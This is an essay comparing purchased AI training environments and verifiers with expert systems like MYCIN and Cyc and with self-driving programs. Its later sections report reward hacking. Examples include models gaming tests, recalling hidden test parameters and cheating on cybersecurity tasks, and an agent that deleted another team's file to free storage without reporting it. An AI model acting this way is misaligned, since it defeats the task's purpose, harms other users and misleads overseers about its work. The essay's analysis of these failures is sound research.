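# Expert Systems and Self-Driving Cars as Precedents for Scaling AI Training Environments

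## Why compare training environments with expert systems and self-driving cars?

A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a code repository or a copy of an office application, in which an AI model acts and improves by reinforcement learning. The model tries something, receives a score, and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Companies that develop large language models build some of these environments and buy many others from vendors, on the theory that enough simulated work will produce a model that can do real work.

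Expert systems and self-driving cars were also prepared for the world one piece at a time. Expert systems, which boomed in the 1980s, ran on rules that people wrote by hand. Self-driving car programs have spent years cataloguing traffic situations, developing simulators and launching in one city after another. Both had great trouble with situations nobody had prepared for, which is why they are worth comparing with training environments. The comparison could also mislead, because a trained model, unlike a hand-written rule, can sometimes apply a skill in a situation no one built an environment for.

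### How a model learns from a task

A task is a goal set within an environment, together with a verifier that scores the result. The verifier, often called a grader, can be a test, a program, or a second model that applies a written rubric. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, describes how this works. The research group Epoch AI published it in January 2026, and it draws on interviews with 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. One of the environments it describes is a copy of Excel.

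The environment here is a working spreadsheet program plus the actions open to the model, such as clicking and typing. The prompt is an instruction to turn a raw sales table into a pivot table (a summary that groups rows and totals them) showing revenue by region. The model selects the data, inserts the pivot table, puts regions in the rows and revenue in the values, and stops. The verifier then compares the result with a reference solution and returns a score, say 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

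The model learns very little from one attempt, so the training software runs the same task many times from the same starting point. The model's choices are partly random, so the attempts differ: one adds up the revenue correctly, another counts the sales instead of adding them, and another misses the last rows. A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each attempt's score with the average. If 4 out of 64 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.0625, so each success is 0.9375 above the average and each failure is 0.0625 below it. GRPO rescales these differences and uses them to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. This makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failed ones slightly less probable, although the score doesn't identify which steps mattered.

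If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the weights don't change. Buyers therefore care a lot about difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and a developer may discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Models also learn slowly this way. When a model trains by predicting the next word-fragment of ordinary text, every fragment carries information. On machine-checkable tasks, as *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out, the model may produce thousands or even millions of fragments before it gets a single bit of information, pass or fail.

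The bit can also be wrong. A verifier that checks only whether the right totals are in the right cells would give full marks to a model that typed them in as plain numbers and never made a pivot table. Earning a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. In one documented case, a coding model looked at later versions of the repository it had to repair. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations".

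### What the money buys

A vendor often delivers an environment as a Docker container (a software package that runs the same way on any machine), along with the tasks and verifiers. One copy of an office application may support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more commonly hold one task each, since a repository with a failing test is easy to set up.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare prices of $20,000 for especially complex software work. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, according to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which Barber and Denain cite, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack, the workplace chat application. Exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing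 per task during training, so a bad task can waste more money on computing than the task itself cost.

At those prices, a Slack-like copy and 300 tasks at $1,000 each would together cost roughly $600,000. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A billion dollars would buy about 1,700 such packages. That is far less software than the world's offices run on, even before counting the different ways two offices use the same program.

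### The two precedents

An expert system is a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions using if-then rules, known as its rule base. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections using rules roughly like "if the organism is round, grows in chains and takes a certain stain, then it is probably a streptococcus." XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using around 1980, turned customers' orders into complete lists of parts. To build such a program, an engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote rules, tested them on cases and took the failures back to the specialist. This process was so slow that it became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The finished programs were also brittle, meaning that they could fail without warning on cases slightly different from those their builders had in mind.

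Self-driving programs had a different problem, the variety of situations on the road. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and since then developers have recorded and invented thousands of traffic situations, run them in simulators, and opened service city by city. Each system has an operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its developer intends it to work. Widening that domain is hard because traffic has a heavy tail. Situations such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light are each rare, but there are so many of them that together they make up a large share of the total probability.

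A purchased training environment is like an expert system's rule base because somebody has to decide in advance what belongs in it. It is also like a driving simulator, since the learner practices on a substitute for the real task and then has to perform the real one.

### The argument against building skills in advance

Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, compared AI training to expert systems in August 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quoted the comparison and built on it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Millidge argued that when models improve on benchmarks, people should think of the billions of dollars paid to PhDs, doctors and other experts to provide questions, example answers and reasoning aimed at exactly those abilities. Millidge called this "like a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Experts now supply many examples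 of their thinking rather than programming it as code, and developers train the model to imitate those examples. Millidge reasoned that a system that needs so much tailored material must lack some core ability to learn, and so came to expect human-level AI slightly later.

The analogy fits the example answers better than the environments. An expert who writes a worked solution is still giving the model a method, though less directly than by writing a rule. With a verifier, the expert specifies only what a good result looks like, and the model has to find the method. This difference does little to weaken Millidge's inference, which depends on how much material the models need and hardly at all on its form.

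Patel argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes training them on Excel and web browsers beforehand pointless, or they won't, which means human-level AI is not close. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might one day need. Some people defended the spending on this training as a step towards an automated AI researcher that would work out how to make machines learn properly. Patel replied that such a researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with slides, and that companies paying to train that skill presumably expect their models to keep generalizing poorly.

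Patel's best example came from a dinner where a biologist said that part of her recent work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point. Someone could build a training pipeline for identifying macrophages on this laboratory's slides, but someone would then have to build another for the laboratory's next small task, and more for other laboratories. Human workers are valuable because they can learn each task by being shown how to do it or told what they got wrong, without a custom training pipeline.

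### Replies

The most practical reply is that even very inefficient training can be worth the cost, because a model has to learn Excel only once for every copy to know it, whereas each person has to learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools like browsers and terminals, but denies that it covers much of most jobs, because so much of a job is specific to one company and changes from day to day. Prices support him here. I think the cost argument fails in the macrophage case, because a verifier for one laboratory's slides can recover its cost only from that laboratory, while a spreadsheet environment can recover its cost from offices everywhere.

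Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputed a different premise in a reply to an earlier essay by Patel. Greenblatt suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's feedback or by checking the outcome themselves, and then adjusting. That is already close to reinforcement learning. On this view, current models fall short because they judge their own work unreliably, especially once training optimizes against that judgment, and because they learn much less from each experience than a person does. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking, while conceding that there was little public evidence of better reinforcement-learning algorithms. If that is right, Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility that models gradually get better at learning on the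 job and that environments remain worth buying throughout.

It is also hard to infer a company's beliefs from what it buys. A company may buy a spreadsheet environment because it thinks its model will never manage spreadsheets otherwise. It may also buy one to give the model practice in general habits, such as recovering from an error halfway through a long job, and expect those habits to transfer to environments not used in training. Patel himself described this second motive in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He said developers are betting that millions of checkable tasks across thousands of varied environments will produce general problem-solving ability, and called the outcome an open empirical question.

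The same Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes another limit, which concerns simulators more than rules. Checking whether a model ordered the right item from a shop is easy, but a thousand copies of the model can't practice on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. So vendors build replicas of applications, which takes a lot of labor, at least until models can write the replicas themselves. There is nothing to replicate for winning a court case or building a business, and the result may take months or years.

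### What Patel and Millidge think now

Both have since changed their views. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked Millidge and two other researchers what technical obstacle could still leave the world without superintelligence in 2036. Millidge answered that AI could become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment, while a gap between simulation and reality remained. This is nearly the same worry as in 2025, but Millidge now thought it unlikely to come true, and said that reinforcement learning already produces some generalization in practice.

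Patel's forecast changed more. In December 2025 he expected human-level AI in "the next decade or two". By 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Progress in mathematics was much of the reason. AI systems had gone from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics where models do best, because its problems are well scoped, results can be checked quickly and persistence is highly rewarded. He now more or less expects that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn will discover how to give machines that ability, which he had called "super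 implausible" a year earlier.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that models lack basic learning capabilities and that this limits their productivity. He said that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. So he still accepts the macrophage argument as a description of current models, but he no longer infers from it that the wait will be long.

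One of the objections Patel answered there came from Cindy Wu, who wrote that most of the work is turning fuzzy aims into metrics that a model can pursue without gaming them, and that this is done through data and environments. Patel replied that AI research already has good general metrics, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He agreed that data matters a lot, but said machine-learning researchers with no other expertise can make the improvements.

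Millidge relied on an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which trained small models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. This supports Millidge's view that outsiders mistake progress in data for progress in algorithms. It also weakens the comparison with expert systems, because the data improved mainly through wider collection and better filtering of web text, not through specialists writing out what they knew. But the experiment covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and tested the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions. Purchased environments are used at a later stage, which still relies on paid experts.

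## Why was expertise so hard to write down as rules?

The builders of MYCIN kept unusually frank records of how they got medical knowledge into it. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected these records, including the team's email arguments, in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*.

### One rule at work

Under rule 036 in MYCIN's rule base, if an organism is gram-negative (it loses the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to live without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is bacteroides, a type of gut bacterium. The .6 is a certainty factor, which gives the strength of belief in a statement on a scale from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

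MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, as van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule whose conclusion was about an organism's identity and tried them in turn. One of these, Rule 036, required the stain result. If other rules could supply the result, MYCIN ran them first, and if they couldn't, it prompted the doctor for it. If the doctor didn't know either, MYCIN ignored the rule. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions.

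Suppose the doctor is certain of the stain and the shape but puts only 0.8 certainty on the organism living without oxygen. MYCIN took the lowest of the three values, 0.8, and multiplied it by the rule's own 0.6 to get 0.48. It treated anything above 0.2 as known, so it kept bacteroides as a possibility. If another rule then supports bacteroides at 0.5, the total rises to 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74. Each further piece of support closes part of the remaining gap to 1. After trying the rules, MYCIN listed the organisms worth treating and chose drugs for them. In one sample consultation, a single antibiotic covered all four organisms on the list.

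The rule base grew to about 500 rules. A programmer could write the arithmetic in an afternoon. The hard part was finding out that those three conditions belonged together and should be given a 0.6.

### Getting rules out of doctors

Doctors weren't used to dissecting their own reasoning, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter of the 1984 book, records that it was "totally useless" to ask them to "tell us all that you know." Discussing particular difficult patients with the doctors, and pressing them to justify each question and decision, did produce facts small enough to become rules.

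Someone then had to enter the rules. The chapter *Knowledge Engineering* reproduces a 1974 session in which a user types a rule into MYCIN in near-English: if a gram-negative rod is anaerobic, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, it is probably a bacteroides. The user rates the conclusion 9 out of 10. MYCIN translates the rule into its internal code and back into English, then displays it as Rule 200 and asks the user to approve it.

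The knowledge engineer ran this work, acting as the intermediary between the expert and the program. The expert told the engineer what to add or change. The engineer edited the rule base and reran a library of old cases, often overnight, to see whether any of the advice had changed. If an old case now came out wrong, the two of them discussed it and edited again. If the old cases still came out right, the expert tried new ones until something failed, and they started over. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases had produced no problems. The team considered the slowness of this loop one of the key problems in building an expert system. In the early years, the team also spent much of its time outside the loop, rewriting the program itself because the experts kept bringing up kinds of knowledge it couldn't handle.

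### Feigenbaum's bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum led the Stanford group behind MYCIN and, before it, DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 that worked out the structure of molecules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful intelligent programs. He thought so because, in his experience, a program's power came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from its reasoning method, which was the part engineers could reuse. By 1984 his colleagues were describing knowledge acquisition as "the critical bottleneck".

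The main example in Feigenbaum's 1977 paper was PUFF, a system that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests and, surprisingly, took little time to build. The engineers removed the infection rules from MYCIN and used 100 carefully chosen cases to extract 55 new rules from a specialist in San Francisco. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with expert diagnoses between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how exactly the severity had to match. The work took less than 50 hours with the expert and less than ten person-weeks of engineering.

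PUFF covered one laboratory's reports on one organ, and its engineers spent less than a day on each rule. INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program for all of internal medicine, covered around 500 diseases after roughly 15 person-years of work, or about a week and a half per disease. The effort per rule or disease seems modest, but engineers had to repeat almost all of the work for each new field because little except the reasoning program carried over from one system to the next.

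### What experts couldn't say

Feigenbaum wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), observing that people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Feigenbaum believed that an outsider could still draw out this private knowledge by patiently going through many specific problems. PUFF's expert was sometimes surprised to find gaps in the program's knowledge, or wrong diagnoses that followed logically from its rules, but more interviews removed most of these problems.

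Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, thought experts often had no underlying rules to write down. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they argued that beginners follow rules, while experts respond to a situation because it resembles thousands they have seen before. An expert pressed for rules goes back to the ones beginners learn. In their best example, Air Force instructors taught trainee pilots a fixed order for scanning the instruments. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes, they found that the instructors didn't follow that order, or any other rule.

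MYCIN's results count against the strongest version of this argument. In an early evaluation outside the clinic, most of a panel of experts judged the program's decisions to be the same as their own, or as good, in 90% of cases. Rules could evidently reproduce an expert's decisions in a narrow field, whether or not the expert used rules to reach them. But MYCIN relied on people for perception. For example, someone had to recognize a rod-shaped organism under a microscope before the program could use that fact. The Dreyfuses' argument applies best to this sort of perception.

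### Whose expertise

Experts also disagreed with each other. In February 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the MYCIN team, passed on a warning from a Stanford professor of infectious diseases that East Coast specialists would probably reject Stanford's certainty factors. Aikins feared that defining the numbers more rigorously would only invite more disagreement. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes this exchange and an experiment that partly answers the worry. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended treatment changed in none. The treatment changed in one case with steps of either a quarter or a third, and in three cases when only 0, 0.5 and 1 were allowed. The treatments changed so little partly because one antibiotic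 often covers many organisms.

The team could tolerate disagreement about a number, but disagreement about concepts was worse. Two specialists might divide up the same illness differently, which left no value to average. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, the team had no tools for reaching a consensus in such cases. Its best solution was to appoint a knowledge base "czar" to keep everything consistent, which meant that users got one person's resolution of the dispute.

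### Rules that depended on each other

Rules appealed to the team because it hoped an expert could add one without looking at the others, but this turned out to be only partly true.

Victor Yu, who was writing MYCIN's rules for meningitis, wanted them to capture many weak clues, each worth 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. Two clues at 0.1 combined to 0.19, just under the program's cutoff of 0.2, so it treated their conclusion as unknown. A third clue at 0.1 brought the total to 0.27, and the program acted on the conclusion. Clancey objected that nobody can weigh such a clue without knowing which others come with it, and that some combinations would make no medical sense. Yu could have written a separate rule for every sensible combination, but he expected that to take far more rules and couldn't have been sure of covering every case. Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule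 without damaging Yu's system.

Overlapping rules caused a different error. Rule 200 repeats all three conditions of Rule 036 and adds two more. If both rules were active and every condition certain, their certainty values of 0.6 and 0.9 would combine to 0.96, which counts the laboratory findings behind Rule 036 twice. The program did not prevent this, so the rule writers had to notice it themselves.

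The formula for combining rules could also cause errors by itself. Eight or nine favorable rules might raise a conclusion's certainty to 0.999, and then one contrary rule at 0.8 would lower it to 0.199, below the cutoff. This occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions until the team changed the formula around 1977, after which the same evidence gave 0.99. Such a fault is hard to find by interviewing a doctor, because each rule is medically sound.

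### The engineer in the middle

The doctors' knowledge reached the program through a knowledge engineer, who wasn't a doctor and had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions. The experts tended to answer in the simplified vocabulary that specialists use with novices, which was probably too crude for expert performance. They also sometimes needed to understand how MYCIN chained rules together and combined certainty factors to write a good rule, although the team had assumed they could ignore both.

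One remedy was to remove the engineer. Randall Davis, a doctoral student in the group, wrote a program called TEIRESIAS. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis, it led them back through the chain of rules to the faulty step and helped them correct it. The team thought the experiment a success, but the infectious-disease specialists never routinely used the whole program. The team concluded that its attempts to depend less on knowledge engineers had been "largely unsuccessful", and observed that experts seemed to have less time to give as the field became more complex. Feigenbaum had already listed a shortage of trained knowledge engineers among the profession's problems in 1977. Looking back on the boom that followed, Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, still identifies acquiring and representing knowledge as the major cost of an expert system.

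### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who had earned his doctorate in Feigenbaum's group, thought the field was wrong to leave out common sense, the sort of knowledge that would tell a medical program that amniotic fluid can't come from a man. Without it, every expert system had to start from nothing. In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he began a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down by hand, once, for every future program to share. Hand entry was supposed to be temporary. Lenat hoped that in the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to start learning the rest from ordinary text. His widely repeated 1986 estimate was that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

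Cyc's staff wrote assertions in a formal language based on logic. They soon met the problem of interacting rules on a much larger scale, because common sense is full of statements that contradict each other outside their proper setting. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. Lenat's team made such contradictions manageable by dividing the knowledge into "microtheories", each covering one setting and consistent only within itself. This meant they had to decide where each assertion belonged.

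Cyc had about a million assertions by 1994 and more than 24 million by 2017. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the final total at around 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The original estimate implied about 700 rules per person-year, and the final figures imply 15,000 assertions. The comparison is rough because an assertion can be much smaller than a rule, but it suggests that Lenat's main mistake was underestimating the number of items, by a factor of about 120, rather than the time each would take.

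Opinions of Cyc differ widely. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a catastrophic failure, and Liu also judges that it failed. Senator lists it among the more significant benefits of the expert-systems period, as an attempt to build a store of common sense that many fields could use. Lenat never gave up on it. Shortly before his death, in a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he proposed joining Cyc to large language models so that its explicit reasoning could make them more trustworthy. Cyc did find paying customers, including a hospital that used it to answer researchers' questions about patient records. But after forty years of hand entry, it still hadn't met Lenat's own test, which was whether it would begin to acquire most of its knowledge by itself.

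### When experts write tasks

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on training environments in a single year, about five times what Cyc cost over forty years. Some of that money goes to experts, who now write tasks and verifiers instead of rules.

Knowledge engineers are mostly no longer needed as translators, because an expert can describe a task in ordinary English and the model can use that description as written. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and skill at prompting matter more for creating tasks than machine-learning skills. The MYCIN team spent years trying to reach that point. Tasks also interfere with each other much less than rules did. Yu had to think about a shared cutoff whenever he chose a number, whereas someone writing a new spreadsheet task can usually ignore the previous 300. Whoever assembles the collection still has to consider it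 as a whole, because developers want tasks that draw on common skills and range smoothly from easy to hard.

Tacit knowledge and disagreement among experts are still problems for training environments, but they affect a smaller part of the work. An expert who can't explain how to fix a program can still write a test that the fixed program should pass. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many solutions pass the same tests while some make better design decisions. To build a verifier that rewards those decisions, someone has to say what makes them better, and two senior engineers may well give different answers. If their tasks go into the same training run without indicating whose standard applies, the model is rewarded for following both.

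The vendors complain about supervision. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard" but managing them and controlling quality is, and another said that this was what limited the company's revenue. In MYCIN's cycle, this work came in the later steps, when the engineer reran old cases and the expert looked for new failures. A small team could do that for 500 rules its members knew well, but a vendor has to do it for thousands of tasks written by contractors in fields its managers may not understand. One safeguard is to have a second person solve a task without seeing the answer, which shows that the task can be solved but takes more expert time.

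The contractors may also be using a language model to do the writing. If so, the developer is paying expert rates for knowledge that a model already has. One researcher raised this worry with Barber and Denain, and Feigenbaum never had to consider it.

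## Is checking work easier than codifying expertise?

A verifier only has to recognize a good result, whereas MYCIN's builders had to find out how a doctor reached one. This difference is the best reason to think that the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck has eased.

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei wrote in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a lot of trial and error to fill in but can be checked at a glance. Other tasks are harder to verify than to do. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a hypothesis that a scientist thinks of in a minute may take years to test. Preparation can make checking easier, for example by supplying the answers to competition mathematics problems or writing thorough tests for code.

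Wei concluded that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually do everything that is both solvable and easy to verify. He called this "verifier's law", though neither ease of training nor verifiability has an agreed unit. The Chinese blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification: the task has an objectively right answer, checking one answer takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the score tracks the real quality of the work with little noise, and the score is continuous, so that it ranks answers instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

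Speed and volume matter because training produces far more attempts than any expert could grade. Enough computing power usually provides both. Objectivity and low noise are harder to achieve, and how much expertise they require depends on the work being checked.

### A bug fix

Software comes closest to Wei's ideal. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024, has the same form as many coding environments. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unfixed code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others pass both before and after a correct fix, and they detect damage elsewhere in the program. Such tests can check the program's behavior without requiring a particular fix. They also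 came with the original human fix, so the benchmark's builders did not have to write most of the checks themselves.

Tests can still give the wrong score. A false pass rewards work that doesn't do the task as intended, either because the model found a trick or because the tests missed a mistake. A false failure gives a score of zero to work that does the task as intended.

False failures were common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's 2025 models, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

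The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required the fix to be written in one specific way. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails immediately. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior that the description left out. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

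OpenAI had already tried to remove these faults before releasing the benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and the 500 in the benchmark passed that review. The audit looked only at problems that o3 often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests, so 59.4% greatly overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. But the rate in training may be closer to that figure, because developers discard tasks that their model already passes most of the time, which removes sound tasks and keeps the ones with broken tests.

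Training on a broken test can also reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Training on such a task would reward attempts that recalled or guessed the name, and give a score of zero to otherwise sound repairs that lacked it.

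Tests also pass a lot of work that the people in charge of a project would reject. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied fixes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the shared code, would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR doesn't regard this as a basic limit on what the agents could do, because they had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human programmer would. The agents are also old by now. Still, a reward based on those tests would have treated the acceptable and unacceptable fixes alike.

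### What a wrong score does to training

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task, solves it honestly in 30, and exploits a flaw in the verifier in another 10. The verifier rewards all 40, so a quarter of the rewarded attempts are exploits. GRPO uses only the scores, so it makes the steps in all 40 attempts more likely.

In general, if *h* is the share of attempts that succeed honestly and *e* the share that succeed by an exploit, exploits make up *e* / (*h* + *e*) of the rewarded attempts. On an easier task, where 30% of attempts succeed honestly and 1% still succeed by an exploit, exploits make up only about 3% of the rewarded attempts. A small flaw therefore does most harm on hard tasks, the ones developers most want to buy. False failures increase the exploits' share. If the verifier in the first example also rejects half of the honest solutions, it rewards 15 honest attempts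 and 10 exploits, and the exploits' share rises from 25% to 40%.

More training doesn't necessarily fix this. If training makes honest solutions and exploits more common by the same factor, the model will end up passing every time, and a quarter of its passes will still be exploits. Training on the task then has no further effect, because every attempt gets the same score. In practice the ratio would probably drift, quite possibly toward exploits, because a two-step trick is easier to learn than a fifty-step repair.

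*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that models passed a set of cybersecurity tasks 41.5% of the time but solved them honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating.

### How often models cheat

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models released within a week of each other, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

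Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, or if it reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. A verifier that measured only free space would have given it full marks. To catch the problem, someone has to think of the other team in advance, which is the sort of common sense that Lenat's staff spent decades entering into Cyc.

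The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table are good evidence that developers can train models not to cheat even though verifiers remain imperfect, but the models may still cheat under other conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions made clear that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. That instruction practically invites cheating, but it also accurately describes many training environments.

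Vaid also found that a false pass can affect other tasks. Among agents that had read about a teammate's cheat being accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The agents had not been trained on the cheat. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat didn't reliably stop the copying, as 34% of agents cheated after seeing a rejection.

### A computer order

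For a bug fix, someone else has usually already done the expert's work. The orders that XCON handled are harder to check, because the checker needs to know most of what the expert knows.

Suppose a customer orders a machine with an eight-slot cabinet, a 500-watt power supply and six circuit boards. A valid configuration puts each board in a slot that fits it, keeps the total power under 500 watts and includes a long enough cable for every connection. A program can check this in a fraction of a second, but only after somebody has entered how much power each board draws, which slots it fits, and that two of the boards overheat when placed side by side. An expert system's rules would have to contain the same facts.

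The verifier's author doesn't have to explain which board to place first, or what to move when the last one won't fit, because the model can find that out by searching. This saves substantial work if the search is the main difficulty. In a catalogue with thousands of parts, the main difficulty is more likely to be collecting the facts.

A missing fact may do more damage in a verifier than in a rule base. An expert system without the overheating rule would occasionally put the two boards together by accident. A model trained against a verifier without that rule makes thousands of attempts, and if putting the boards together saves a cable and earns a better score, training will push it towards doing so every time.

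There are ways to check an order without listing the constraints, but each breaks one of Wei's conditions. Comparing the model's configuration with an expert's is quick, but it rejects every valid configuration except the expert's. Building the machine and switching it on would catch nearly every mistake, including ones the expert didn't know about, but it takes days and uses up parts.

### A legal memo

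Suppose a lawyer wants a model to write a memo on whether a client can leave a lease early. No automated test can grade the memo, so the lawyer writes a rubric and a second model applies it. The rubric might give 30 points for finding the clause that allows early exit, 30 for spotting that notice is due next week, 20 for citing the right precedent and 20 for recommending what to do.

For a single memo, this is easier than writing rules for a legal expert system. But the lawyer still has to say what makes the memo good, and MYCIN's doctors found it hard to answer that question about their own decisions. Assigning points also raises the same problem as certainty factors. Somebody has to decide that the deadline is worth 30 and the precedent 20, and another lawyer might reverse them. In a medical memo about stopping a patient's blood thinner before an operation, a cardiologist worried about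 a stroke and a surgeon worried about bleeding could easily disagree about which point matters most.

Rubrics also produce both kinds of error. A memo could make all four points and score 100 but wrongly assure the client that no more rent is due, which would be a false pass. Another memo might notice that the landlord has already broken the lease, which makes the exit clause irrelevant. It could be the best memo and still score 20. The lawyer can add a line to the rubric for each of these, as the MYCIN team added rules after each failed case, but can't be sure when to stop, for the same reason the team couldn't.

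### What a careful rubric costs

Programmers have gone furthest in putting this sort of judgment into a rubric. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 coding tasks from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, and each spent over 40 hours on each task they wrote.

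Cognition's grading combines tests with rubric items. Some items are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The rest, such as style and readability, add to the score according to their weight. Cognition prefers to grade with a program when a program can decide the result. For instance, it runs the tests the model wrote on the original, broken code, because tests that pass there can't be detecting the bug.

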